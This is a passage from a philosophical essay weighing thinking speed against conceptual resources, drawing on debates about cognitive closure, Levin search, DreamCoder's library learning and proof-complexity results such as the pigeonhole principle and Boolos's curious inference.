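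Now suppose the program has nineteen unlabelled buttons that each add one chapter, and the user only has to press them in the right order. There are about 122 quadrillion possible orders, so choosing the right one takes about 57 bits. If a single button produces the whole book, one click is enough. All three programs have the same expressive power, because the user can type any text on the keyboard.

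Rule and Piantadosi measure how much of a concept a mind *possesses* as *T* − *R*, where *T* is the total information in the concept and *R* is the information the mind still needs to select it from all the others. The program with nineteen buttons possesses all but 57 of the 587,000 bits in *The Hobbit*, while the ordinary word processor possesses almost none of them. Like the word processor, a human mind could be able to express every possible idea and still possess almost none of the information in the one it needs.

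With unlimited time, a universal mind could go through every string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and the right idea would be somewhere on the list, but the mind would still have to recognise it. Even trying the nineteen chapters in every order would take nearly four billion years at one order per second. A mind working a million times faster would need nearly four thousand years, and no realistic speed would let it find the whole text by trying random characters.

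Defenders of universality can reply that people don't search like this. Someone arranging the chapters would read them and notice that Bilbo has to leave home before he can meet the dragon. Deutsch thinks knowledge grows through guesses and criticism, with each improved guess as the starting point for the next. This greatly reduces the search if a partly correct idea looks better than a wrong one.

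Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may be biased towards thinking of time and space as Newton did. If so, someone learning relativity might need more information than the theory contains, because they also have to overcome the bias. Rule and Piantadosi call a concept like relativity mildly "anti-possessed". People did discover relativity, so the bias can be overcome. But concepts that work well for everyday purposes can make a particular insight harder to reach, even for a universal mind.

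### Minds that are closed to some truths

Several philosophers and linguists think that some truths would stay out of reach even with unlimited time. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts the representations it can work with, so there must be some thoughts it is not equipped to have. He called this *epistemic boundedness*. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis explain in *The end of science?* (2020) that he applied it to every cognitive system, evolved or not, and considered the idea of an unbounded one incoherent. This is separate from his argument that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept.

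The universal machine is a problem for Fodor's reasoning. Its structure is finite and fixed, but it can compute anything that any other machine can. So a built-in structure does not by itself limit what a system can express. Fodor would need to show either that the human mind's structure is more restrictive than the universal machine's or that thinking involves more than computing.

Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people have not solved but could, from *mysteries*, which they could never solve. He thinks people have a "science-forming faculty" that, like any other biological capacity, must have limits. A dog will never understand prime numbers, and he regards it as a truism that there are things we will never understand either. Steven Pinker adds that our ancestors didn't need to understand the whole universe to survive, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could.

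The argument from survival would also imply that we can't understand prime numbers or quantum mechanics, since our ancestors didn't need those either. Evolution evidently produced abilities that reach far beyond their original uses. Chomsky may still be right that those abilities have limits, but we can't tell from biology where the limits are, or whether any truths lie beyond them.

Colin McGinn goes further and names specific truths that he thinks humans can't grasp. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its concept-forming procedures "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property, a definition that *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) examines in detail. He thinks human minds are closed to the property that connects consciousness with the brain, and to the answers to some other old philosophical questions, such as those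 about free will and the nature of the self. In his view, the answers are not supernatural, and a differently constructed mind might find them easy.

McGinn's definition refers to a mind's ways of forming concepts, not to the concepts it currently has. A faster mind would form new concepts sooner but in the same ways. So if McGinn is right about a single property, no increase in speed would help a human mind understand it, even on the growing reading, where a fast mind keeps learning.

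McGinn explains the limit by conjecturing that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He claims that consciousness can't be understood in this way as a product of brain components. Boudry and colleagues answer that his conjecture has little to do with current cognitive science. They also find it paradoxical, because to know that our minds aren't suited to understanding consciousness, McGinn would have to know a good deal about consciousness, which he says we can't.

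### People who never get past the age of nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel offers a better model of human limits than Vinge's dog. He imagines people whose mental age never rises above nine. They can talk, count and ask questions, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem about the limits of mathematical proof. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand, that person would be right, even though none of them could give an example. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

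Deutsch could reply that Nagel assumes what he, Deutsch, denies. Real nine-year-olds go on learning, and Nagel stipulates that his do not. The example therefore can't establish whether a mind that has language and asks questions could get permanently stuck. It does show that the idea of such a mind makes sense, which Nagel needed to show because Donald Davidson had cast doubt on it.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson considered the claim that some beings might think in concepts completely different from ours. He argued roughly as follows:

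1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. So a completely different scheme would be a language that is mostly true but that we could not translate at all.
3. We can only tell that some noises are a language by working out what the speakers believe and mean. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think they were speaking.
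4. We also don't know what it means for a foreign sentence to be true unless we can state its truth conditions in our own words. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
5. So we can't make sense of a true but completely untranslatable language.

He extended the argument to languages we could translate only in part. To translate anything, we have to assume that the speakers are right about most things by our standards. He thought that once we assume this, we can't clearly distinguish speakers who have different concepts from ours from speakers who share our concepts but hold different opinions.

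Nagel replies that one of his nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to conclude that no truths lie beyond their understanding, and we know that this conclusion would be false. The reply works against the claim that the limits of our own language limit what there is. It works less well against Davidson's third step, which is about evidence, because we have plenty of evidence that nine-year-olds speak a language, and we can translate it.

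Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility of a mind that shares none of our concepts. A smarter mind that lived in the same world would presumably agree with us about stones, numbers and the weather, and might have only a few concepts that we lack. Vinge's and Bostrom's claims require only those few. Davidson's extension of his argument to partial failure of translation doesn't rule them out either, since the difficulty of distinguishing concepts from opinions doesn't mean that people can learn every concept a smarter mind has.

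### Having a theory and making sense of it

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People are *representationally closed* to something if they can never produce a true theory of it, and *psychologically closed* to a theory if they can never find it intuitive. McGinn concludes that people will never have the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is mostly that they find the subject bewildering, and people can have a theory even if it thoroughly confuses them.

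For example, mathematicians can't picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, the way they can picture a cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and can prove things about its symmetries. Quantum mechanics is a more important example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. If human minds count as closed to quantum mechanics, a mind can be closed to a subject and still do very successful science about it. If they don't, feeling baffled by consciousness is only weak evidence that human minds are closed to it.

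Daniel Dennett complained in a 1991 review that McGinn drew conclusions about the limits of human thought without looking at the concepts scientists had recently developed. In 2017 he added that anyone who states a question that people will supposedly never answer gives them something to investigate, and so begins the process that might prove the claim wrong. This is a fair warning against giving up early. But people can ask a question without having the concepts needed to answer it, and if there are questions that nobody can even formulate, the process will never begin for them.

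Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn and Chomsky consider only a single, unaided brain. Writing enlarges memory, and mathematical models let climate scientists study a system that no one could follow in their head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists in the huge collaboration that found it collectively do. The paper compares animal minds to adding machines, which have rigid limits, and the human mind, together with its culture, to a universal computer.

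Teaching can also make a theory more intuitive. Physics students first learn to think of an atom as a small solar system, then learn where that picture fails, and later replace it with quantum mechanics. Beginners can only trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before calculating it. Analogies can also build on one another. The solar system itself once seemed bizarre, and Newton explained its orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it never lands.

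Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time, because human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since then. So Boudry and colleagues expect each advance in knowledge to take more effort than the last, but with no definite point at which progress has to stop.

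This is good evidence that nobody can infer the limits of human understanding from the brain. It is weaker evidence that there are no limits, because all the examples are things that people came to understand. If there were truths they could never reach, the history of science would contain no record of them. Boudry and colleagues challenge their opponents to show that no possible combination of tools would solve a given mystery. Nobody could show that, or that some combination will always work, and Boudry and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a permanent limit.

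Their argument also depends on a lenient standard for understanding. If having a correct theory is enough, people can understand a great deal that makes no sense to them. But someone who produces a correct theory by running a smarter mind's program may then count as understanding it too. Physicists are in a better position than the person in Searle's Chinese room, because they know what their equations are about and why they accept them. If future scientists no longer knew these things, few people would say they understood their own theories.

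### What people cannot even imagine

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert is more worried about questions that nobody can ask. In an essay excerpted on the Santa Fe Institute's website, he doubts that his dog can imagine that its food comes in cans made from processed rocks, or that machines produce the white lines in the sky. The dog has no questions about these things, so they don't baffle it.

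Wolpert (2022) calls language perhaps the most important tool people have developed for thinking, but argues that it is "horribly limited". Because human mathematics depends on language, he suspects that mathematics is deeply limited too. Everything mathematicians write is a finite string of symbols, and he asks whether this is a fact about mathematics or about us. He also thinks our tools may have extended our existing abilities without giving us new kinds. This directly challenges Boudry and colleagues, because an instrument that turns ultraviolet light into a visible image helps only with things that have a counterpart we can perceive.

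Rule and Piantadosi don't consider finite strings much of a restriction, since Turing's machines use nothing else and can carry out every computation. There are more real numbers than finite strings, so most real numbers have no description of their own, but any other mind that works with finite strings has the same limit. To get beyond it, a mind would have to think in a way that no computer could reproduce, and no one knows whether that is physically possible.

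The philosopher Matti Eklund tries to say more precisely what might be missing. His book *Alien Structure* (2024) is about languages that differ from ours in the kinds of meaning their expressions have. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he calls one language alien relative to another if additional elements give it a different structure. Such a language would need whole categories of expression that ours lacks, or other ways of combining them, rather than just a few unfamiliar concepts.

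Unusual grammar is not enough either. *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* (Eklund) discusses Jorge Luis Borges's invented language, which has no nouns. Instead of saying that the moon rose above the river, its speakers say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The language still relies on verbs, which we have too. Mahant's (2025) book review, *Alien Structure*, describes a similar case in which every word belongs to a single category and a sentence is just a row of words. But English speakers can paraphrase "αβγ" by saying that α, β and γ stand in a certain relation.

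Eklund believes that truly alien languages are possible mainly because he thinks it would be a miracle if the familiar ones already included every kind. But something very similar happened with computers, when Turing's simple machine turned out to be able to compute whatever any other machine can. Kinds of meaning may not work like kinds of computation, but we can't assume that there must always be more of them.

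If angels spoke an alien language with the word "flurg", we could stipulate that our word *F* refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund accepts that we could describe alien things in this indirect way, but denies that we would be representing them as the angels do. Richardson disagrees in *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026), arguing that we could also stipulate that *F* has the same logical form as "flurg", or at least preserves whatever matters about it. In his view, human languages can represent anything that any language can.

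Richardson thinks we might lack *direct* understanding, in which a listener hears a sentence and thereby has the thought it expresses. People could know that "flurg" refers to something, and even use it correctly in conversation with angels, without being able to have the angels' thoughts. This seems right, but it means that having the word achieves much less than it first seemed to. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, the new word gives us a label for the concept and almost none of the information in it. Still, Eklund allows that people might in principle be able to learn an alien language.

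### What more time could and could not change

Some of these disagreements are about what is possible in principle. Rule and Piantadosi think every thought is a computation, while Wolpert suspects that reality may include things our symbols can't capture. McGinn thinks human ways of forming concepts can never reach certain truths, however fast we think, while Deutsch thinks they can reach anything that has an explanation. Davidson and Nagel disagree about whether the idea of thoughts completely beyond us even makes sense.

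The disputes over Searle's room, theories that nobody finds intuitive and the angels' language are different because they are largely about what counts as understanding. People could agree on everything a person in the room can do and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. More time might turn a routine into insight, as it does for children learning long division, but nobody has shown that it always would.

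The arguments about memory, lifespan and finding the right idea among all the possible ones concern what a human mind can understand in practice. So does the swamp described by Boudry and colleagues, who expect progress to become slower and more expensive but not to stop. Thinking faster clearly helps with all of these except the size of working memory.

Deutsch could therefore be right in principle without refuting Bostrom, whose claim is about what minds can do in practice. People might be able to express, understand and eventually find an idea, but only after searching for longer than the age of the universe, even if they thought a million times faster than they do now. A mind with more suitable concepts might find the same idea in an afternoon.

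## How much speed is one new concept worth?

A mind that lacks a useful concept can often reach the same result by a longer route, and a faster mind covers a longer route in the same time. The extra speed it needs depends on how quickly the work grows with the length of the route. In a blind search, the work grows exponentially.

### Six more steps for a million times the speed

Suppose a mind has *b* concepts and can solve a problem only by combining *d* of them in the right order. It has *b* choices for the first place, *b* for the second and so on, so there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences to test. A lock with four dials of ten digits each likewise has 10<sup>4</sup>, or 10,000, combinations.

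A mind that runs *s* times as fast can test *s* times as many sequences in the same period. With *b* concepts to choose from, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by *b*, so the speed-up allows *k* extra steps, where *b*<sup>*k*</sup> = *s*, or *k* = log *s* / log *b*. With ten concepts, a millionfold speed-up adds six steps. A mind that needed a year to test every sequence of eight concepts could then test every sequence of fourteen in the same time. With a hundred concepts, the same speed-up would add only three steps.

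By the same formula, a new concept that shortens the solution by *k* steps is worth a speed-up of about *b*<sup>*k*</sup>. This ignores, for the moment, that the concept also adds one more option to every choice. With ten concepts, saving six steps is worth as much as thinking a million times faster.

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, use this estimate for the search for mathematical proofs. They infer that any searcher can generally find proofs only up to a maximum length, and that this length grows only with the logarithm of the time available. In their view, the main way past this limit is to shorten the proofs by using abstractions.

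### Sorting a list in five calls or thirty-two

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that learns to write short computer programs. Each task consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers paired with the same lists in order, and the system has to find a program that turns each input into the right output. It starts with a small set of basic operations. In each cycle, it first searches for programs that solve the tasks. Then it looks for pieces that its solutions share, names the most useful ones and adds them to a library. Finally, it trains a neural network to guess which operations a new task is likely to need, partly on random problems it generates from the library.

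DreamCoder cycled through 109 list problems and added about twenty operations to its library. One of the first was *filter*, which keeps only the items in a list that meet some condition. DreamCoder used filter to build an operation that finds the largest number in a list, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. A program can then sort a list simply by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. DreamCoder found this sorting program, which has five function calls, in under ten minutes.

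Written out in the starting vocabulary, the same program has 32 function calls. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. The universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. To finish in ten minutes, the search would have to run at least 5 × 10<sup>76</sup> times faster, which is about 255 doublings of speed.

We shouldn't credit all of this speedup to the library, because the neural network also guided the ten-minute search, while the brute-force search had no guidance. The 10<sup>72</sup> years is also how long brute force would take to find one particular program. A good programmer could probably write a shorter sorting program from the same basic operations, and brute force would find it sooner, though perhaps still not within anyone's lifetime.

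The tests with parts of the system switched off are better evidence. In two of the domains, DreamCoder had to write programs that draw a given picture or build a given tower of blocks. The full system learned to solve nearly all the problems that the researchers had held back for testing. With only library learning switched off, or only the neural network, it never solved more than 60 per cent of them, so it needed both to reach the higher score.

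Ellis and colleagues also tested the effect of time directly by giving a plain search in the starting vocabulary 24 hours per problem, enough to try up to 400 million programs. It too solved no more than 60 per cent of the drawing or tower problems. The full DreamCoder system took 54 seconds on average for the problems it solved across all domains, so the plain search had roughly 1,600 times as long. This comparison leaves out the time DreamCoder spent learning, typically about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

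Another test shows what happens when a concept is missing. The system saw five American phone numbers, such as (608) 819-2220, and had to infer their pattern. The full system got it exactly right. With library learning off, the system found a pattern that fitted all five examples but allowed any character in place of the opening bracket and the hyphen, so it also produced strings like m627) 674,0602.

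### When a new concept slows a mind down

A larger vocabulary can slow a search, because each new concept is one more thing to consider at every step. A mind with ten concepts has 10<sup>32</sup> possible sequences to search when a problem's solution is 32 steps long. If an eleventh concept shortens the solution to 20 steps, the number of sequences falls to 11<sup>20</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, so the concept is worth a speed-up by a factor of about 150 billion. If it shortens the solution to 30 steps, it is worth a factor of about six. If it saves only one step, the search takes longer than before.

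If the new concept is useless for a problem, the mind has 11<sup>32</sup> sequences to test and needs 21 times as long as it would without the concept. Twenty useless concepts would make the search nearly two million billion times slower, whereas a faster brain never makes it slower.

Ellis and colleagues describe the same trade-off in DreamCoder. The difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth. The library reduces the depth but increases the breadth, and the neural network brings the breadth down again by ruling out unlikely choices.

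The choice of new concepts therefore matters a great deal. In one comparison, a version of DreamCoder that stored every solution it found as a new operation, without looking for common pieces, solved fewer problems than the full system. In the conference version of the work, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) ran an older system on twenty basic programming exercises. The older system built a library of fourteen functions but could not solve the hardest exercises, which involve combining two lists item by item. DreamCoder solved all twenty with eleven functions, because its functions were more general.

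### A search that eventually finds everything

So far the searching mind has had to spell out every step using a fixed stock of concepts. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a more general search, which applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number.

Levin's method runs every possible program, but gives short ones more time. Programs are strings of zeros and ones, and a program of length *l* gets a share of 2<sup>−*l*</sup> of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. The search starts with a small time budget and gives each program its share. If none produces a solution, the search doubles the budget and starts again. Suppose some program of length *l* solves the problem in time *t*, including the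 time to check the answer. It gets enough time once the budget reaches 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, so the whole search takes within a small factor of that time.

Finding a 20-bit program that runs for one second would take about 12 days, and finding a 40-bit one would take about 35,000 years. A mind running a million times faster could find the 40-bit program in 13 days, so a millionfold speed-up is worth about 20 bits of program length, or one bit for each doubling of speed.

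The number of bits a solution takes depends on the language, because an idea can be short in one language and long in another, just as it can in different conceptual frameworks. The *invariance theorem* limits how large the difference can be. If two languages can both express every computation, then any program in one has an equivalent in the other that is longer by at most a constant *c*. To translate programs from the second language into the first, we can write an interpreter for the second language in the first and put any program in the second language after it. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, an obituary of the American researcher who founded this branch of mathematics, traces the theorem to a report he published in November 1960.

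Together, the two results imply that enough speed can replace any concept. If a mind's solution is *k* bits longer because it lacks a concept, it needs to be about 2<sup>*k*</sup> times faster to find the solution in the same time. By the invariance theorem, *k* is never more than *c*, so a mind can make up for lacking a whole framework with a speed-up of about 2<sup>*c*</sup>, multiplied by the slowdown from running the interpreter. If the framework takes 100 bits to define, the speed-up needed is more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

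This ceiling doesn't rise as problems get harder, whereas in the first calculation a concept's value grew with the number of steps it saved. The results differ because Levin's search includes programs that first define a new term and then use it any number of times. Such a program spells out the term's meaning only once, while a mind that can't define terms has to spell it out at every use.

These theorems support Deutsch about what is possible in principle and Bostrom about what is possible in practice, since nobody could make up for a slowdown by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. They apply only where the mind can recognise a solution, as it can with factors and proofs.

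### Pigeons and holes

A lucky guess could have saved all the work in the search examples, but luck doesn't help with some theorems in logic, because even their shortest proofs are enormous without the right concepts.

The *pigeonhole principle* says that if *n* + 1 pigeons go into *n* holes, at least two must share a hole. This is obvious to anyone who can count. To state it without numbers, a logician can use one yes-or-no statement for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 2". The task is to show that it can't be true both that every pigeon is in some hole and that no two are in the same one.

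*Resolution* is a simple proof method that many computer programs use. It infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps in every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with *n*, so even a mind that always guessed the right next step would have to write them all out.

Stephen Cook had already found a way round this in 1976, by letting the prover define new statements in terms of the old ones. The prover removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon has left. The new statements describe where the pigeons are after the move. For example, "Pigeon 3 is now in hole 2" means that pigeon 3 was already there, or that it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole 2. This leaves *n* pigeons in *n* − 1 holes, and still no two share a hole. The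 prover defines new statements for each further move until two pigeons are left with one hole. The length of this proof grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

The exponential difference that definitions make in this example depends on resolution being a very restricted method, in which every line is a list of alternatives. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary textbook logic, which allows more complicated lines, has fairly short proofs of the pigeonhole principle without any new definitions, because its formulas can express counting. Either the right definitions or more complicated lines can make up for what resolution lacks, so the example doesn't show that definitions make an exponential difference to reasoning in general.

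Logicians call the textbook system a *Frege system*, and call it *Extended Frege* if it also allows definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether definitions ever shorten proofs by more than a polynomial factor, the usual dividing line between a manageable saving and an enormous one. To show that they do, somebody would first have to find a family of true statements with no short proofs in a Frege system. According to *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026), no known technique has been able to prove this for any such family, despite decades of research.

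The most recent results concern weaker systems. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (October 2026) proves the result in its title for a Frege system that allows only very shallow formulas, though these may include a form of counting. For formulas of any fixed depth, the same question has been open since the late 1980s. Logicians know more about non-classical logics, which have fewer rules. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (September 2026) showed that adding a single rule to one of these logics, such as one that lets the prover use an assumption more than once, can make some proofs exponentially shorter. This holds even when both versions allow definitions, so in these logics definitions cannot always make up for a missing rule.

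There may also be truths that definitions don't help prove. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) discusses a conjecture by Jan Krajíček and Alexander Razborov that Extended Frege has no short proof, for any problem, that solving it takes very large circuits. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that if any proof system had short proofs of every truth of propositional logic, then NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different, would be the same. If they are different, no conceptual framework makes every truth of propositional logic easy to prove.

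### A proof nobody could write down

In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the philosopher George Boolos gave a much more extreme example. It has five premises, which are easiest to read as statements about the whole numbers from one upwards:

1. *f*(*n*, 1) = 2, for every *n*.
2. *f*(1, *y* + 1) = *f*(1, *y*) + 2.
3. *f*(*x* + 1, *y* + 1) = *f*(*x*, *f*(*x* + 1, *y*)).
4. The number 1 has the property *D*.
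5. If a number has the property *D*, so does the next one.

The conclusion, that *f*(5, 5) has the property *D*, is clearly true, because premises 4 and 5 give the property to every number in turn. But *f* grows very fast. *f*(1, *y*) is twice *y*, and *f*(2, *y*) is 2 to the power *y*. *f*(3, *y*) is a tower of *y* twos, each one the exponent of the one below, so *f*(3, 4) is 65,536. *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and *f*(5, 5) is far larger than that.

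*First-order logic*, the standard logic of mathematics textbooks, allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties or sets of numbers. With these premises, a first-order proof essentially has to go through the numbers one by one from 1 to *f*(5, 5). The philosopher Jeffrey Ketland points out that just writing *f*(5, 5) in the notation of the premises takes at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

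*Second-order logic* also allows statements about all sets, and with these the proof fits on about a page. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. Let *N* be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The first three premises imply that if *x* and *y* are in *N*, so is *f*(*x*, *y*). Since 5 is in *N*, *f*(5, 5) is too. By premises 4 and 5, the things with the property *D* form an inductive set, so everything in *N* has the property, including *f*(5, 5). In *Boolos Curious Inference*, Ketland divided this proof into fourteen lemmas, and a proof-checking program verified each of them quickly.

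Christoph Benzmüller and Manfred Kerber note in *A Lost Proof* that Boolos described a whole family of such problems, whose first-order proofs exceed any limit on length while a higher-order proof stays short. Kurt Gödel had announced the general result in 1936. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some statements can be proved in both a weaker and a stronger logic, but if the shortest proof in the stronger logic has length n, the shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(n).

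This result seems to conflict with the invariance theorem, which limited how much a mind can lose by lacking a framework, but the two are about different minds. Gödel's prover has to stay within the weaker logic. A mind that can run any program could come across the rules of second-order logic as one more set of instructions for rearranging symbols, then write out Boolos's short proof. But it would also need a reason to believe that the new rules lead only to true conclusions, and it can't get one just by searching faster.

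A first-order thinker can state the conclusion of Boolos's inference but can't express the concept of an inductive set, and without that concept the proof is out of reach in practice. So a missing primitive can make an insight unreachable in practice even if the insight itself doesn't contain it.

### One definition and a fifth of a second

A mind may also have all the right primitives and fail to combine them. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several computer programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. The programs could express everything in the short proof, but none could find it unaided.

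The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of a condition that holds for *x* and *y* when *f*(*x*, *y*) belongs to every such set. Three of the programs now solved the problem within the 300-second limit. The fastest, E, took 13.8 seconds, and the slowest took 231. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E solved the problem in 0.2 seconds, but none of the other programs solved it. E worked out the intermediate lemmas itself, which surprised the researchers, who had expected that step to need human ingenuity too.

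We can't say how much speed the definition was worth. The researchers explain that the programs' designers deliberately left out steps that introduce new definitions, because so many are possible that allowing them makes a search hard to control. A program of that kind could run a thousand times faster and still not find the short proof, because its method would never produce the definition, even though it could express it. In 2022 the researchers thought that a program could learn to propose such definitions, and they sketched a general recipe. In the version by Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025), a person still supplied one or two definitions before the automatic proof began.

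### Three hundred layers of definitions

Pigeons and fast-growing functions are specially chosen examples, and ordinary mathematics might depend on its concepts much less. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) tests this on MathLib, a library of several hundred thousand definitions and theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. The paper replaces each term with its definition and repeats this until only Lean's basic terms are left.

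The typical entry is between 50 and 120 words and symbols long, whether it depends on a few layers of earlier definitions or on hundreds. When an entry is written out in full, its length roughly doubles with each layer. The deepest entries have about 300 layers. The longest one is a theorem in algebraic geometry, which Barkeshli and colleagues say was originally about 600 lines long and comes to about 10<sup>104</sup> basic terms when written out in full. They add that even machines a billion times faster than us could not deal with proofs that long.

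The figure somewhat exaggerates the work a mind without definitions would have to do. It counts each lemma in full every time another proof uses it, and a thinker who had proved something once would not usually prove it again. But the thinker would need some way to refer back to the result, and a name for it is already a chunk.

Aksenov and colleagues compare this to place value. A mind whose only sign is for one needs a million signs to write a million. If it also has signs for ten, a hundred and so on, it needs at most 54 to write any number below a million, and one more sign multiplies its range by ten. They also proved that new signs don't always help this much. When any letter in a string can follow any other, a modest set of abbreviations shortens the hardest cases by at most a constant factor, because there are too many different strings for a few abbreviations to cover.

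They suggest that human mathematics is the small part of all possible mathematics where definitions help. That may be true of mathematics itself, or it may be true only because people can't find or remember anything else. In the second case, a mind much faster than ours could explore some regions where concepts make little difference, and its speed would be a real advantage there.

### Searching with some idea of where to look

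One objection to all these calculations is that nobody thinks by trying every combination. A chess player considers a few of the thirty or forty available moves, and a mathematician has some sense of which approaches are promising.

Guidance can greatly change how much speed a new concept is worth. Barkeshli and colleagues account for it by replacing *b* with an effective number of choices, which in a good system is not much more than one. If that number is 1.1, a millionfold speed-up lets the search go 145 steps further instead of six. Shortening a solution from 32 steps to five is then equivalent to a speed-up of only 13 times, compared with 10<sup>27</sup> times in the blind search with ten choices.

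Splitting up the problem also helps. A searcher who works forwards from what they know and backwards from what they want to prove only has to get halfway from each end. In the blind search with ten concepts, a millionfold speed-up then lets them find proofs twelve steps longer. If they could first guess every tenth step of the proof and then fill in the gaps, the same speed-up would add sixty steps.

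Speed helps most when a problem lets you check each step separately. If each dial of a lock clicks when it reaches the correct digit, a lock with 32 dials takes at most 320 tries instead of 10<sup>32</sup>. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a mind a million times faster can solve problems a million times longer in the same time. Deutsch's method of guesses and criticism relies on such problems, and there is no general answer to how common they are.

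But good guidance differs from speed, because a faster mind, by definition, makes the same choices sooner. Guidance usually comes from having solved similar problems, and it depends on the concepts the mind uses to describe them. DreamCoder's neural network learned from problems made up of library operations, so a better library gave it better problems to practice on. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (2023) describes the reverse, turning what such a network has learned into new library entries. It may therefore be impossible to say exactly how much of an expert's advantage comes from concepts and how much from knowing where to look. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) doesn't separate the two, and treats learning in general as picking up structure that reduces the time needed to solve new problems.

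Guidance also doesn't shorten the solution. Even a perfectly guided search, with only one choice at each step, has to go through every step. Haken's and Boolos's results are about the shortest proofs in a given vocabulary, so they apply just as much to a thinker with perfect intuition. These are worst cases, though, and most problems people care about may not be like them. People also choose problems they have some hope of solving with the concepts they have.

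### Who pays for the concept

The comparison so far has left out the time it takes to find the new concept, which also requires a search. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the time needed to find an abstraction grows exponentially with its size and in proportion to the amount of material to be searched. If so, extra speed increases the size of the concepts a mind can find as slowly as it increases the length of the proofs it can find.

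The searcher can avoid much of this search by building large concepts out of small ones. DreamCoder never had to find "the *n*th largest number" among all the programs of that length, because it already had concepts for filtering a list and finding its largest number. In its hardest test, Ellis and colleagues turned off its neural network and gave it only the twenty basic exercises and a few operations from a 1959 programming language. DreamCoder worked out most of the standard tools for working with lists. This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of computing time. At a million times the speed, that much computing time would shrink to less than half a minute.

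A concept also stays useful after the mind has found it. A year of computing is a long time to spend on solving twenty exercises, but not on building tools that thousands of later programs can use. Someone who compares speed and concepts on a single problem will therefore undervalue the concept, unless they leave out the computing needed to find it, in which case they may overvalue it.

DreamCoder could shorten its search by learning concepts only because its tasks suited that approach. Ellis and colleagues say that some problems must be easy enough to solve with the starting vocabulary, and that the abstractions learned from these must be useful for the harder ones. Easy problems about lists would not prepare the system for hard problems about networks. Without suitable easy problems, it would have nothing to build its first concepts from and would have to try one combination after another.

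## Can more thinking produce the concept that is missing?

DreamCoder finished with concepts it did not start with, but it built all of them from operations its designers had supplied. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people, too, cannot learn a concept they could not already express. If he was right, a faster mind only reaches the same possible thoughts sooner. But if thinking can produce new concepts, speed and concepts are not entirely separate limits.

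### Fodor's argument against learning

Fodor first published the argument in 1975. It goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it is and test them against experience.
2. A mind can test a hypothesis only if it can state it, and it has to state it in concepts it already has.
3. A hypothesis that gets the new concept right already expresses that concept.
4. So the mind could express the concept before it learned anything, and learning never adds to its expressive power.

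In a typical laboratory task, a person looks at shapes of various sizes and colours and has to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Anyone who works this out already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or", and has only discovered which combination goes with the word. Fodor called this *belief fixation* and denied that it was concept learning. Belief fixation could never supply a new primitive concept, because a person can't express a primitive by combining other concepts, and so couldn't state the right hypothesis without already having it.

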